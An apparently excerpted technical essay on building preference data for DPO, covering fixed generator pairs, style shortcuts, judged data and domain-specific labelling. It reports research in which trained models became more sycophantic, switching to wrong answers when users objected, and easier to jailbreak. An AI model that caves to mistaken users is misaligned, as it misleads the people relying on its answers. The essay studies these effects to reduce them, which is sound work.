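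Generators are easy to tell apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to recognise which of five chatbots had written a response, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Models from one family are more alike, but the classifier was still right 63.1% to 85.5% of the time for pairs of Qwen 2.5 models. Formatting explains only part of this. For four models from different families, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 91.4% when the models had to write plain text without formatting. Using two generators from the same family therefore reduces the differences unrelated to quality but doesn't remove them.

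### Several targets, one direction

The theorem that Geng and colleagues proved about partly wrong labels can be extended from one target to several with the same geometry, although the extension below is not theirs. Give each trait k, such as mathematics or truthfulness, its own ideal weights θ*_k, and let α_ck, α_rk and α_0k be the cosines of the chosen teacher, the rejected teacher and the student with those weights. Every trait shares the same average training step, θ_c − θ_r. If all the weights have length 1, a small step of size λ changes the student's cosine with target k by about

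λ [ (α_ck − α_rk) − α_0k ⟨θ_0, θ_c − θ_r⟩ ]

The last term is zero when the student resembles both teachers equally. A trait then improves if the chosen teacher is better at it and gets worse if the rejected teacher is better.

Suppose the chosen teacher leads by 0.30 on one trait and 0.20 on another, and trails by 0.20 on a third. Its average lead is 0.10, so an ability score that weights the traits equally would rank the teachers correctly. But training on the resulting labels would make the student worse on the third trait. Swapping the labels would improve that trait but worsen the other two.

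Size labels work best when the generators are far apart in ability, but a wide gap makes them worse for any trait that declines with ability. If a trait has a correlation of −0.5 with ability across models, the formula for a known gap implies that the stronger of two models is worse on that trait 53% of the time when they are 0.2 standard deviations apart in ability, and 79% of the time when they are 2 apart. If a trait is unrelated to ability, the stronger model is worse on it half the time, regardless of the gap. With five traits that are unrelated to ability and independent of one another, the stronger model has only a 3% chance of being better on all five.

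This picture is simplified because a language model can learn different things from different prompts. A trait that the training prompts never elicit might hardly change. The extension predicts the direction of side effects better than their size.

### More capable but easier to jailbreak

Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote the chosen responses in Tülu's best delta learning run, is more capable than Qwen 2.5 1.5B but worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It averaged 57.6 on three tests of resistance, against 71.1 for the 1.5B model. Geng and colleagues also tested Tülu after training on each dataset:

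| Training data | Chosen model's resistance | Rejected model's resistance | Tülu's resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 90.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 71.1 | 66.8 | 89.2 |
| Llama 3B over 1B | 80.5 | 74.4 | 82.0 |
| Original judged data | | | 79.1 |
| Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 57.6 | 71.1 | 74.7 |

As the extension predicts, the only pair whose chosen model was less resistant than its rejected one lowered Tülu's resistance the most, by 15.4 points. But that difference can't explain the whole drop, because the judged data also lowered Tülu's resistance, by 11.0 points. The Llama pair lowered it by 8.1, even though its chosen model was the more resistant one. On one of the tests, Llama 3B scored 95.0 and Llama 1B 87.0, yet training on their pairs took Tülu from 87.7 to 73.0.

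Geng and colleagues suspect the prompts, which all four datasets share. If the prompts don't bring out a useful difference in safety, we have no reason to expect training to teach one. They attribute the extra harm from the Qwen 3B pair to its chosen model being easier to jailbreak. This is plausible, but the increase over the judged data is only 4.4 points.

Refusal of plainly harmful requests hardly changed, going from 96.2 to 96.3. Someone who checked only those requests and the capability benchmarks would have seen a large improvement and no drawback.

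### Sycophancy from ordinary-looking pairs

Blank and colleagues found a clearer case in Olmo 3. They gave models 1,000 exam questions that every model in the study could answer, then objected with one of 11 user replies, such as "Are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is the share of conversations in which the model switched to a wrong answer. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 that answers directly, the rate rose from 12.5% before preference training to 31.6% after.

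In almost half of Olmo's preference pairs, the chosen response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. A student trained on only these pairs gave in 38.1% of the time, compared with 21.1% for one trained on only the judged pairs. Qwen3 32B gave in just 13.6% of the time, but that was more than 22 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, at 0.6%. The first student was therefore far more sycophantic than either Qwen model, as in the bullet-point example.

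To test this more widely, Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on different pairs of generators. If the generators' sycophancy rates are s_C and s_R, then ln(s_C / s_R) predicted the student's rate with an R² of 0.76. The table shows some of the pairs:

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's rate | Rejected model's rate | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 38.1% |
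| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama 8B over 1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | 11.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 17.9% |

The chosen model's own sycophancy rate is a poor guide to how sycophantic the student will be. Llama 8B is more than three times as sycophantic as Qwen3 32B, but the student trained with Llama 8B as the chosen model came out less sycophantic than the one trained with Qwen3 32B, because the ratio of the chosen model's sycophancy rate to the rejected model's was much smaller.

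The R² makes the rule look more general than it is. Six of the pairs include Qwen3 0.6B, whose very low sycophancy rate produces extreme ratios in both directions. Among the ten pairs without it, the published rates give an R² of only about 0.18. For example, Qwen3 14B is slightly less sycophantic than Qwen3 4B, yet preferring the 14B model's responses nearly doubled the student's rate. A very large difference in sycophancy seems to pass to the student, but the ratio predicts little when the generators are similarly sycophantic.

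Another possible explanation is that training a student to prefer any larger model's responses makes it more sycophantic. The OLMo 2 pair helps test this because its larger model is less sycophantic. The student's sycophancy rate was 11.9% when the larger model's responses were chosen and 17.9% when they were rejected. This modestly supports the ratio over size as the explanation, though the evidence comes from a single pair of models.

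Reversing the labels on Olmo's Qwen3 pairs nearly removed the behaviour, but it also lowered the student's accuracy on MMLU from 56.3% to 39.3%. Part of that loss came from wordiness the student had picked up from Qwen3 0.6B, which often made it hit the length limit before giving an answer. Among answers with a readable choice, accuracy still fell from about 57% to 50%. So the reversal improved one trait and damaged another, as the several-target picture predicts.

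#### No bad examples to remove

The cause is hard to find by reading Olmo's data. Blank and colleagues found only 11 pairs out of 260,000 in which a user corrected the model on a fact, and none in which the model wrongly gave in. When just one of the two responses endorsed a user's false belief, that response was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Taken at face value, the pairs discourage agreeing with a mistaken user.

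Blank and colleagues used changes in the student's internal activations during training to find and remove the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible for sycophancy, but sycophancy did not fall. The same technique had worked in Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, where OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO to comply with harmful requests it had previously refused. Removing the flagged pairs and retraining reduced that behaviour significantly, so the technique probably failed on sycophancy because the signal for sycophancy is spread so thinly. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports more broadly that, for most behaviours, no filtering method beat random removal.

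Blank and colleagues also tried to strengthen the signal by selecting pairs with a method from *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, a 2026 paper on signals in a dataset that aren't visible in any single example. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs made students at most 3 points more sycophantic than training on 25,000 random pairs. The number of pairs mattered much more. With random subsets of the Qwen3 pairs, the sycophancy rate was 14.3% for 10,000 pairs, 27.3% for 50,000 and 33.0% for 100,000.

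Learning from the contrast between chosen and rejected responses is an important part of the effect. Plain imitation of the chosen responses raised the rate only to 21.3%, while six other contrastive training methods raised it at least as much as DPO did. However, all the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the test covers one form of sycophancy. When the user's objection named a specific wrong answer, the student gave in 97.5% of the time before preference training, so there was almost no room for an increase.

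### When style gives away the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well a single feature predicts the label. Let f be a yes-or-no feature of a response, such as whether it has bullet points, and let p_c and p_r be the shares of C's and R's responses that have it. Guess that the response with the feature is the chosen one, and toss a coin if both have it or neither does. If the two generators write independently, the accuracy of this guess is

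Acc_f = p_c(1 − p_r) + ½ [ p_c p_r + (1 − p_c)(1 − p_r) ] = ½ + ½ (p_c − p_r)

If R has the feature more often than C, guessing the other way does better than chance, so in general

Acc_f = ½ + ½ |p_c − p_r|

The same formula applies to correct answers. If C solves 70% of the problems and R 50%, correctness predicts the label 60% of the time. If C uses bullet points in 90% of its solutions and R in 30%, bullet points predict it 80% of the time. The student can reduce its loss faster by learning about bullet points than by learning mathematics.

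A check across the whole dataset can miss this completely. In the next example, half the prompts are about mathematics and half ask for letters:

| Domain | C uses bullet points | R uses bullet points | Best guess from bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 90% | 30% | 80% right |
| Letters | 10% | 70% | 80% right |
| Both together | 50% | 50% | 50% right |

The two generators use bullet points equally often overall, but the student receives the prompt as well as the response, so it can learn to prefer bullet points in mathematics and avoid them in letters. It will then rank 80% of the pairs correctly without having learned anything about quality.

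Learning even a harmless style can keep the student from learning other things, because DPO gives less weight to pairs that the student already ranks correctly. If style alone puts a pair in the right order by a margin of 3 inside the σ of the loss, the pair's weight in the gradient falls to about a tenth of its initial value, and the student misses most of what the pair could have taught about mathematics.

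### Fixed pairs against judged data

Curci and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They took the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models, and replaced those responses with responses from a fixed pair of generators. The original data raised the student's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Five different fixed pairs changed it by −0.14 points on average, with a range of −0.88 to +0.67.

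They also trained other students, this time measuring the change in average score on seven benchmarks. The last column is for a mixture of nine generators without a judge.

| Student | Judged data | Average of five fixed pairs | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

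Fixed pairs helped these students slightly, so the negative average for OLMo 2 1B isn't typical. Judged data was clearly better for the three smaller students. For Mistral 7B, judged data added only 0.52 points, less than the 0.80 points from one fixed pair, Gemma 2 27B over 9B.

Several signs point to style as the cause. During training, students ranked fixed pairs correctly much more often than judged ones, but this didn't improve their benchmark scores. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier that saw only formatting separated chosen from rejected responses perfectly for one pair of generators and fairly well for another. In the Qwen3 pairs, the larger model's response was longer about 82% of the time. Length didn't distinguish the responses in the OLMo 2 pairs, and students learned little from those pairs too. Curci and colleagues did not remove the style differences and retrain,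 so the evidence that style caused the poor results is indirect.

These results are hard to reconcile with the original success, in which size labels raised Tülu's average by 6.2 points. Geng and colleagues also repeated the recipe on OLMo 2 7B, which is larger than the student that gained nothing but from the same family. The 7B model's average rose from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 when it was trained on judged data. Lee and colleagues also succeeded with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. Fixed pairs can therefore work, but the experiments differ in at least three ways that might matter.

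The most important factor is probably the distance between the student and the model that generated the chosen responses. Geng and colleagues took their chosen responses from models near or below Tülu's level, and found that using two much stronger generators could make Tülu worse. Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter student on chosen responses from models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The student's own responses may have been too far from both the chosen and the rejected ones for the contrast to be useful.

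The two datasets also differ in response length. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the rejected responses averaged 777 tokens and the chosen ones 709, perhaps because the small model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Part of what Tülu learned may have been to avoid this repetition. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the limit, and in their Qwen3 pairs the chosen response was usually longer.

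Finally, the tests differ. Curci and colleagues didn't use AlpacaEval 2, which accounted for about a third of Tülu's gain, but this leaves most of the gain unexplained. On present evidence, a fixed pair can match judged data for some students of 7 or 8 billion parameters, but it is risky to assume the same for a smaller student or different generators.

### How far judges and larger pools help

Using more generators should weaken the link between authorship and the label. Suppose strong models use bullet points in 60% of their responses and weak models in 40%. With a fixed pair, bullet points predict the label 60% of the time. If a judge compares strong and weak models and picks the strong model's response 80% of the time, the figure falls to 56%. It would fall to 50% only if bullet points had no connection with what the judge rewards. The student will still learn whatever strong models tend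 to do more often, but less strongly.

The nine-generator mixture in the table above tests variety without a judge. Curci and colleagues grouped the models into three tiers by benchmark score and always chose the response from the higher tier. This helped three of the four students but fell well short of judged data. Much of the gain was in following precise instructions, the skill that Olmo 3's reasoning version lost after training on a fixed pair. Qwen1.5 4B, for instance, gained 9.1 points on IFEval but lost an average of 0.9 on the other six benchmarks.

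Most of the nine generators were also absent from the fixed pairs, so variety may not explain all of the gain. A second mixture that used only the models from the fixed pairs beat the fixed-pair average by 0.24, 0.39 and 0.35 points for three students and fell 0.04 points short for the fourth, so the effect of variety alone looks small.

Judged data does better on sycophancy than stronger-model labels do. Tülu's sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% after training on its original judged data, but rose from 11.4% to 27.0% when Blank and colleagues replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. However, Olmo's judged pairs raised its sycophancy rate, and Tülu's judged data made it easier to jailbreak. A judge that scores general helpfulness won't necessarily penalise a response for a trait that shows up only under pressure from a user.

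For safety training, who writes the responses may matter even more. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, built preference pairs from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts in several ways and trained six students on each set. They then measured how often jailbreaks succeeded. The averages across the six students are:

| How the pairs were made | Successful jailbreaks |
|---|---|
| Larger model's response over the student's own | 55% |
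| GPT-4o's response over the student's own | 54% |
| Best over worst from a pool of 11 models, ranked by a reward model | 22% |
| Best over worst of the student's own responses, ranked by a reward model | 14% |

When Wang and colleagues built pairs from general prompts in the same ways, scores on standard benchmarks hardly differed, so a capability test would not reveal such a large difference in safety.

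In the methods with a fixed chosen source, unlike in delta learning, the student itself writes the rejected responses. If the student properly refuses a harmful request, the label still marks that refusal as worse. This may account for some of the harm. Simple corrections didn't help in a related set that paired human-chosen responses with the student's own. Matching their lengths changed the jailbreak rate from 51% to 49%, and cleaning up the formatting raised it to 60%.

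If the student writes both responses, authorship no longer distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one, and the label depends entirely on the reward model's ranking. This takes more work than looking up two ability scores, but the new pairs need no human labelling. Where size labels are the only practical option, testing both generators for the traits that matter is a simple precaution. The 22-fold difference in sycophancy between Qwen3 32B and 0.6B was measurable before either model wrote any training responses. Analysing the finished dataset may catch more. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports predicting, before any training, which behaviours DPO would strengthen or weaken, with an R² of 0.9.

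## Choosing preference data by domain

A developer who knew how the ranking of generators changes between domains could label preference pairs by domain instead of by one overall score. If one generator were better at mathematics and another at writing letters, the developer could prefer the first generator's responses in mathematics pairs and the second's in letter pairs. A factor structure could help by showing which kinds of prompt need their own ranking and which can share one.

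The procedure would have six steps:

1. Sort the prompts into domains, keeping two kinds of prompt apart if different generators are good at them.
2. Estimate each generator's ability in each domain, and how uncertain that estimate is.
3. In each domain, pick two generators whose order is very probable and whose gap is large enough to teach something.
4. Where no pair of generators qualifies, have a judge compare the responses.
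5. Measure unwanted traits, such as sycophancy, in both generators, and replace any pair whose chosen generator shows much more of them.
6. Use more than one pair of generators in each domain if possible, so that one model's habits don't run through all the chosen responses.

### Three generators and three domains

Suppose a developer has three generators and wants equal numbers of preference pairs about mathematics, coding and personal letters. The strengths below are invented and use the Bradley–Terry scale, where a generator with a strength 1 higher than another's wins 73% of the time. Benchmark abilities are not on this scale, and the developer would need some judged responses from each domain to convert them.

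| Generator | Mathematics | Coding | Letters | Average | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 12% |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10% |
| C | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1% |

A developer who saw only the averages would pair A with C for every prompt and label A as preferred, because their averages are furthest apart. The labels would be right on 92% of the mathematics pairs, 62% of the coding pairs and 23% of the letter pairs.

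Suppose the developer uses the domain columns and requires a gap of at least 1 and 95% confidence in the order. Each gap has a standard error of 0.35. A over C passes easily in mathematics, and C over A passes in letters with a gap of 1.2. No coding pair passes, since even A over C has a gap of only 0.5 and a 92% chance of being correctly ordered, so the developer sends the coding prompts to a judge.

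For mathematics, the sycophancy rates make A over B a safer choice than A over C, although it lowers label accuracy from 92% to 82%. A gives in to mistaken users 12 times as often as C, but only slightly more often than B. Blank and colleagues found that a 22-fold ratio made a student far more sycophantic than either of its generators. The pair for letters can stay the same because its chosen generator is the less sycophantic one.

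| Domain | Overall score picks | Labels right | Domain profile picks | Labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A over C | 92% | A over B | 82% |
| Coding | A over C | 62% | Judge | 80% (assumed) |
| Letters | A over C | 23% | C over A | 77% |
| Average | | 59% | | 80% |

Using B over A for half the letters would add a second source of chosen responses, but it would lower label accuracy for that half to 73%. Curci and colleagues found only a small benefit from variety alone, so this developer might reasonably skip the sixth step.

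Most of the improvement comes from letters, where the order reverses. If C had also been the weakest at letters, the overall score would have worked well in every domain except coding.

### Rating prompts by what they demand

Prompts are easy to sort when they come from clearly separate domains. In *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026), a classifier put 99.7% of such prompts in the right domain. It is harder to sort a prompt that belongs to two domains, such as a request to explain a mortgage calculation kindly to a worried relative.

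*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by rating each item's demands on 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 and above. Eleven scales are for cognitive skills such as quantitative reasoning, five are for kinds of knowledge, and two are for how unusual and how long the task is. Each item also gets a nineteenth number for how hard its answer is to guess. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. *Nature* published the work in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

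GPT-4o applied the written rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample that five people also rated, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with their consensus.

A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items on which no other demand is higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant items correctly. Repeating the hardest of those items 500 times would push its accuracy below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3. Unlike item response theory, this method uses only the model's own answers and a fixed scale.

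In the profiles of 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size, while training a model to reason at length improved its quantitative and logical reasoning. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and the 405-billion-parameter Llama had nearly the same overall accuracy, 70% and 68%. Llama is probably better on history questions and the reasoning model on logic questions, but one overall score would not show this.

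Zhou and colleagues also trained a simple predictor for each model, which used the 19 numbers to estimate whether the model would pass an item. They measured how often a predictor gave a higher chance of passing to a random item the model passed than to a random item it failed, where guessing would score 0.5. On new items from familiar benchmarks, the predictors scored 0.84, the same as a fine-tuned language model that read the question itself. On unfamiliar tasks, they scored 0.81 and the fine-tuned model scored 0.79. On unfamiliar benchmarks, their score fell to 0.75, which was still well ahead of the alternatives.

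Such predictions could show which prompts will produce a useful contrast. Suppose A has a 90% chance of solving a problem and C has a 30% chance. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them will be right 66% of the time, and in 95% of those cases it will be A. If C's chance is 85%, exactly one will be right only 22% of the time, and it will be A in just 61% of those cases. A developer could therefore treat A's answers as preferred to C's on the first kind of problem and skip the second kind.

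The method predicts correct answers, so it is weakest on tasks such as writing a personal letter, which have no correct answer and where an overall score is most likely to fail. Few of the benchmark items demanded much skill in expression, and only about 300 were useful for measuring the understanding of other minds. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) may help with such prompts. It reports that the reward a model's response will receive on a given prompt is easy to predict before the model writes anything. The usefulness of that prediction depends on the quality of the reward model.

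### How large a gap, and from which generator

Fairly direct evidence supports requiring a minimum gap. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) had language models write 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They took seven responses at fixed points from the lowest score to the highest, and trained a separate model with DPO on each of the 21 possible pairings. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 48.2% when the chosen response scored two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected one scored two below. With the same chosen response, it was only 34.6% when the rejected one scored one standard deviation above the mean.

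Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gave a win rate about 3 points below the best pairing, even though the training loss was lower. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The lowest-scoring of 200 responses may also be bad in some obvious way, such as endless repetition, so that training on it does little to correct ordinary mistakes. Because the same model wrote both responses in these experiments, the results support a minimum gap in quality but don't show how far apart two different generators should be.

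The generators should also suit the student. Many developers take responses from the strongest model available, but *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) criticises the assumption that a teacher's test performance measures the quality of its data. In *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative close to choosing generators by domain. They trained a small router to send each prompt to one of 15 or 19 teachers, and the student learned by imitating the responses.

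The router learned from 2,500 prompts that every teacher had answered. Each answer's score was 60% quality and 40% learnability. Quality was measured by a reward model or by correctness, and learnability by the probability the student already assigned to the text. The router sent more than 95% of prompts to teachers smaller than the strongest one. Five small students averaged 2.7 to 5.6 points higher across six benchmarks than they did with the strongest teacher alone.

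However, the router beat the best-matched single teacher by only 0.9 to 1.8 points, so for four of the five students, most of the gain came from finding a better teacher for the whole dataset rather than from sending different prompts to different teachers. The students also learned by imitating single responses, so the experiment did not test which response in a pair to reject.

Developers can compare generators with little data. In *The Signal is in the Steps* (2025), a score based on the probability the student model assigned to each reasoning step ranked the teachers as well with 200 prompts as with 817. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) used a fixed rule that always preferred a 70-billion-parameter model's answer to the original human one. In a check of 200 pairs, an AI judge's choices matched 96.5% of the rule's labels.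 The margin of error is under 3 points, so a developer could run a check of the same size in every domain.

### Training on several domains at once

Training a model on preference data from several domains together can make it worse in some of them, even when the labels in each domain are good. In *AutoMixAlign*, Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on a 7-billion-parameter model with preference data for chat, coding and safety. The average in the last column includes a second coding test.

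| Training data | Precise instructions | Chat | Coding | Avoiding toxic text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 8.6 | 49.9 | 51.6 | 39.2 |
| Chat only | 43.4 | 16.1 | 44.6 | 69.8 | 44.9 |
| Coding only | 35.9 | 9.9 | 52.2 | 76.3 | 46.3 |
| Safety only | 29.0 | 6.7 | 48.6 | 100.0 | 47.0 |
| All, simply pooled | 38.6 | 11.3 | 50.0 | 99.9 | 51.0 |
| All, in equal shares | 47.5 | 11.8 | 27.7 | 100.0 | 45.0 |
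| All, with adaptive weights | 48.4 | 17.8 | 54.3 | 95.9 | 54.4 |

Training on safety data alone made the model worse at following instructions and at chat. Giving each domain an equal share of the data nearly halved its coding score. But in another experiment, with only chat and safety data, equal shares scored 53.2 and simple pooling 49.4, so neither fixed mixture is reliable.

The adaptive method first trains a specialist on each domain. For each training pair z from domain i, it then compares the general model's DPO loss L(θ, z) with the specialist's loss L(θ_i, z):

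excess loss = max( L(θ, z) − L(θ_i, z), 0 )

Training gives more weight to the domain with the largest average excess loss, and a pair adds nothing to that loss once the general model does as well on it as the specialist. The process takes about twice as many training steps as ordinary DPO, which is less compute than trying many mixtures. Corrado and colleagues tested it on only one base model.

Reward models have similar trouble with mixed domains. *RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model that writes a critique before picking the better response. Trained only on mathematics data, the model picked the better response in 96.4% of mathematics pairs in one benchmark. Adding coding data lowered this to 94.0%, and adding safety data as well lowered it to 92.6%. Training on mathematics alone also lowered the model's accuracy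 on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%.

To address this, they trained a specialist for each of the three domains and combined them into a new model. During training, the new model writes critiques, and the specialist for each critique's domain scores every token. The new model reached 95.8% on mathematics, 95.0% on coding and 84.1% on safety, while a model trained on the mixed data reached 92.6%, 93.8% and 82.2%.

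Balancing the domains mattered here too. Mathematics critiques were long and made up 63% of the tokens. Without a correction for this, average accuracy fell by 3.4 points on coding and 2.5 on safety, but hardly changed on mathematics. The specialists don't cover everything people want, though. The combined model scored 65.0% on one test of creative writing, below the 67.7% for mixed training.

Both experiments support keeping track of domains during training. But the researchers chose ordinary categories as domains in advance, and the preference labels already existed, so the experiments don't show that a factor analysis would find better domains or that an ability profile would label the pairs well.

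### Item response theory and training examples

Researchers have also used item response theory to choose training examples, so far mostly with a single trait. *ZPD Detector* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rasch model to find questions that a language model has about a 50% chance of answering correctly. Llama 3 8B scored 69.5% after training on 15% of a set of school mathematics problems chosen this way, compared with 64.9% for a random 15% and 69.3% for the full set. When the method chose 1%, 5% or 10%, its lead over random selection was at most 1.1 points.

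The Rasch model plays a smaller role here than it might seem, because Yang and colleagues calculated each question's difficulty from the loss of the model they were about to train, with a correction for confident mistakes, rather than from other models' answers. In effect, the formula selects the questions whose loss is closest to the level at which the model is right half the time.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Teacher with Student Preferences for Tailored Training Data Generation*, combined item response theory with DPO. For each of 23 reasoning tasks, they used the two-parameter model to pick the 40 questions that best separated strong models from weak ones. They then showed a small student model one draft training example at a time and counted how many of the 40 questions it answered correctly. To teach a larger model to write better examples, they trained it on pairs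 with the most helpful drafts as chosen responses and the least helpful as rejected ones. The student's accuracy after training on the larger model's examples rose from 37.6% to 42.0%. They used item response theory to shorten the test, not to choose generators or domains.

Difficulty may be the wrong criterion for choosing training data. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested five measures of difficulty and found that picking the hardest examples often worked no better than picking at random. The more a selection's mix of examples differed from the full dataset's, the worse the trained model did, with correlations of −0.71 to −0.90. On the varied Tülu 3 training data, taking one example from each cluster of similar ones beat every other method when the selection was small. These results favour sorting prompts into domains and covering them all, though the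 experiments trained models to imitate examples and did not use preference pairs.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects preference pairs by the difference between the two responses' DPO rewards, without estimating any latent trait.

### The missing comparison

A search of work from 2025 and 2026 turned up no experiment that compares factor-guided pairing with pairing by a single score. A good one would use the same prompts, generators and student throughout, include at least one domain where the overall order reverses, and build five datasets of equal size:

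| Dataset | How it labels the pairs |
|---|---|
| Single score | By the generators' overall order |
| Named domains | By their order within ordinary categories, such as coding |
| Factor profile | By their order on the estimated dimensions each prompt draws on |
| Shuffled profile | By the factor profile's orders, assigned to the wrong prompts |
| Judge | By a judge's verdict on each pair of responses |

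Comparing the factor profile with named domains would show whether the factor analysis improves on common sense. The shuffled profile would show how much of the benefit comes from using the generators in both roles. Each dataset would need several training runs, because results often vary by a fraction of a point between runs.

The researchers would have to report results for each domain separately. In the worked example, the two methods give opposite labels only for letters, so an average over many mathematics and coding benchmarks could hide the effect.

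### Whether the factors are worth finding

Factors describe how existing models differ, which may not match what training can change. In Corrado and colleagues' experiment, for example, training on coding pairs raised the score for avoiding toxic text from 51.6 to 76.3, which few people would have predicted from the abilities involved.

This mismatch matters less for labelling pairs, because the generators are existing models and the label depends only on how they differ. To decide how much data each domain should get, a developer would do better to train a specialist on each domain and test it on all the other domains.

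Factors also change as new models appear. Zhou and colleagues point out that the factors found in language models changed within months, from Burnell and colleagues' three to Ilić and Gignac's general factor. But a downloaded generator doesn't change, so its profile only has to stay accurate until it has written its responses.

Item difficulty may be more stable than the factors. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the answers of more than 4,000 models. Newer Qwen3 models, which were not in that pool, still did steadily worse as the questions got harder. The paper also gives a reason to vary difficulty within each domain. Models trained only on easy or only on hard questions improved little at the other end of the range, and sometimes got worse.

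Dimensions that come from a few dozen related models are also unstable. A developer with three generators can avoid this problem by comparing them directly in each domain. If the true gap between two of them is 1, about 14 judged contests are typically enough to be 95% sure of their order. If the gap is 0.2, it takes about 270, but such a pair is too close to use. This approach mostly replaces factor analysis with ordinary domain names and a few dozen contests. Factor analysis would still help if it revealed a split nobody had thought to test, such as the one between direct harmful requests and those inside a scenario.

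The simplest alternative is to have a judge compare every pair. In the worked example, using the profile avoids two thirds of those judgements. At about $10,000 to mark all of Tülu 3's preference data, the saving would be less than $7,000, a small sum for a large company. A judge can also recognise the 23% of letters on which A did better than C, all of which the profile gets wrong.

But judges' accuracy also varies by domain. On one demanding benchmark, Su and colleagues' reward model from mixed training was right on 90% of safety pairs but only 59% of coding pairs. In the worked example, always choosing A over C is right on 62% of coding pairs, so a judge with 59% accuracy would label them slightly worse. A developer should therefore check the judge against known answers in each domain before using it to label the uncertain pairs.
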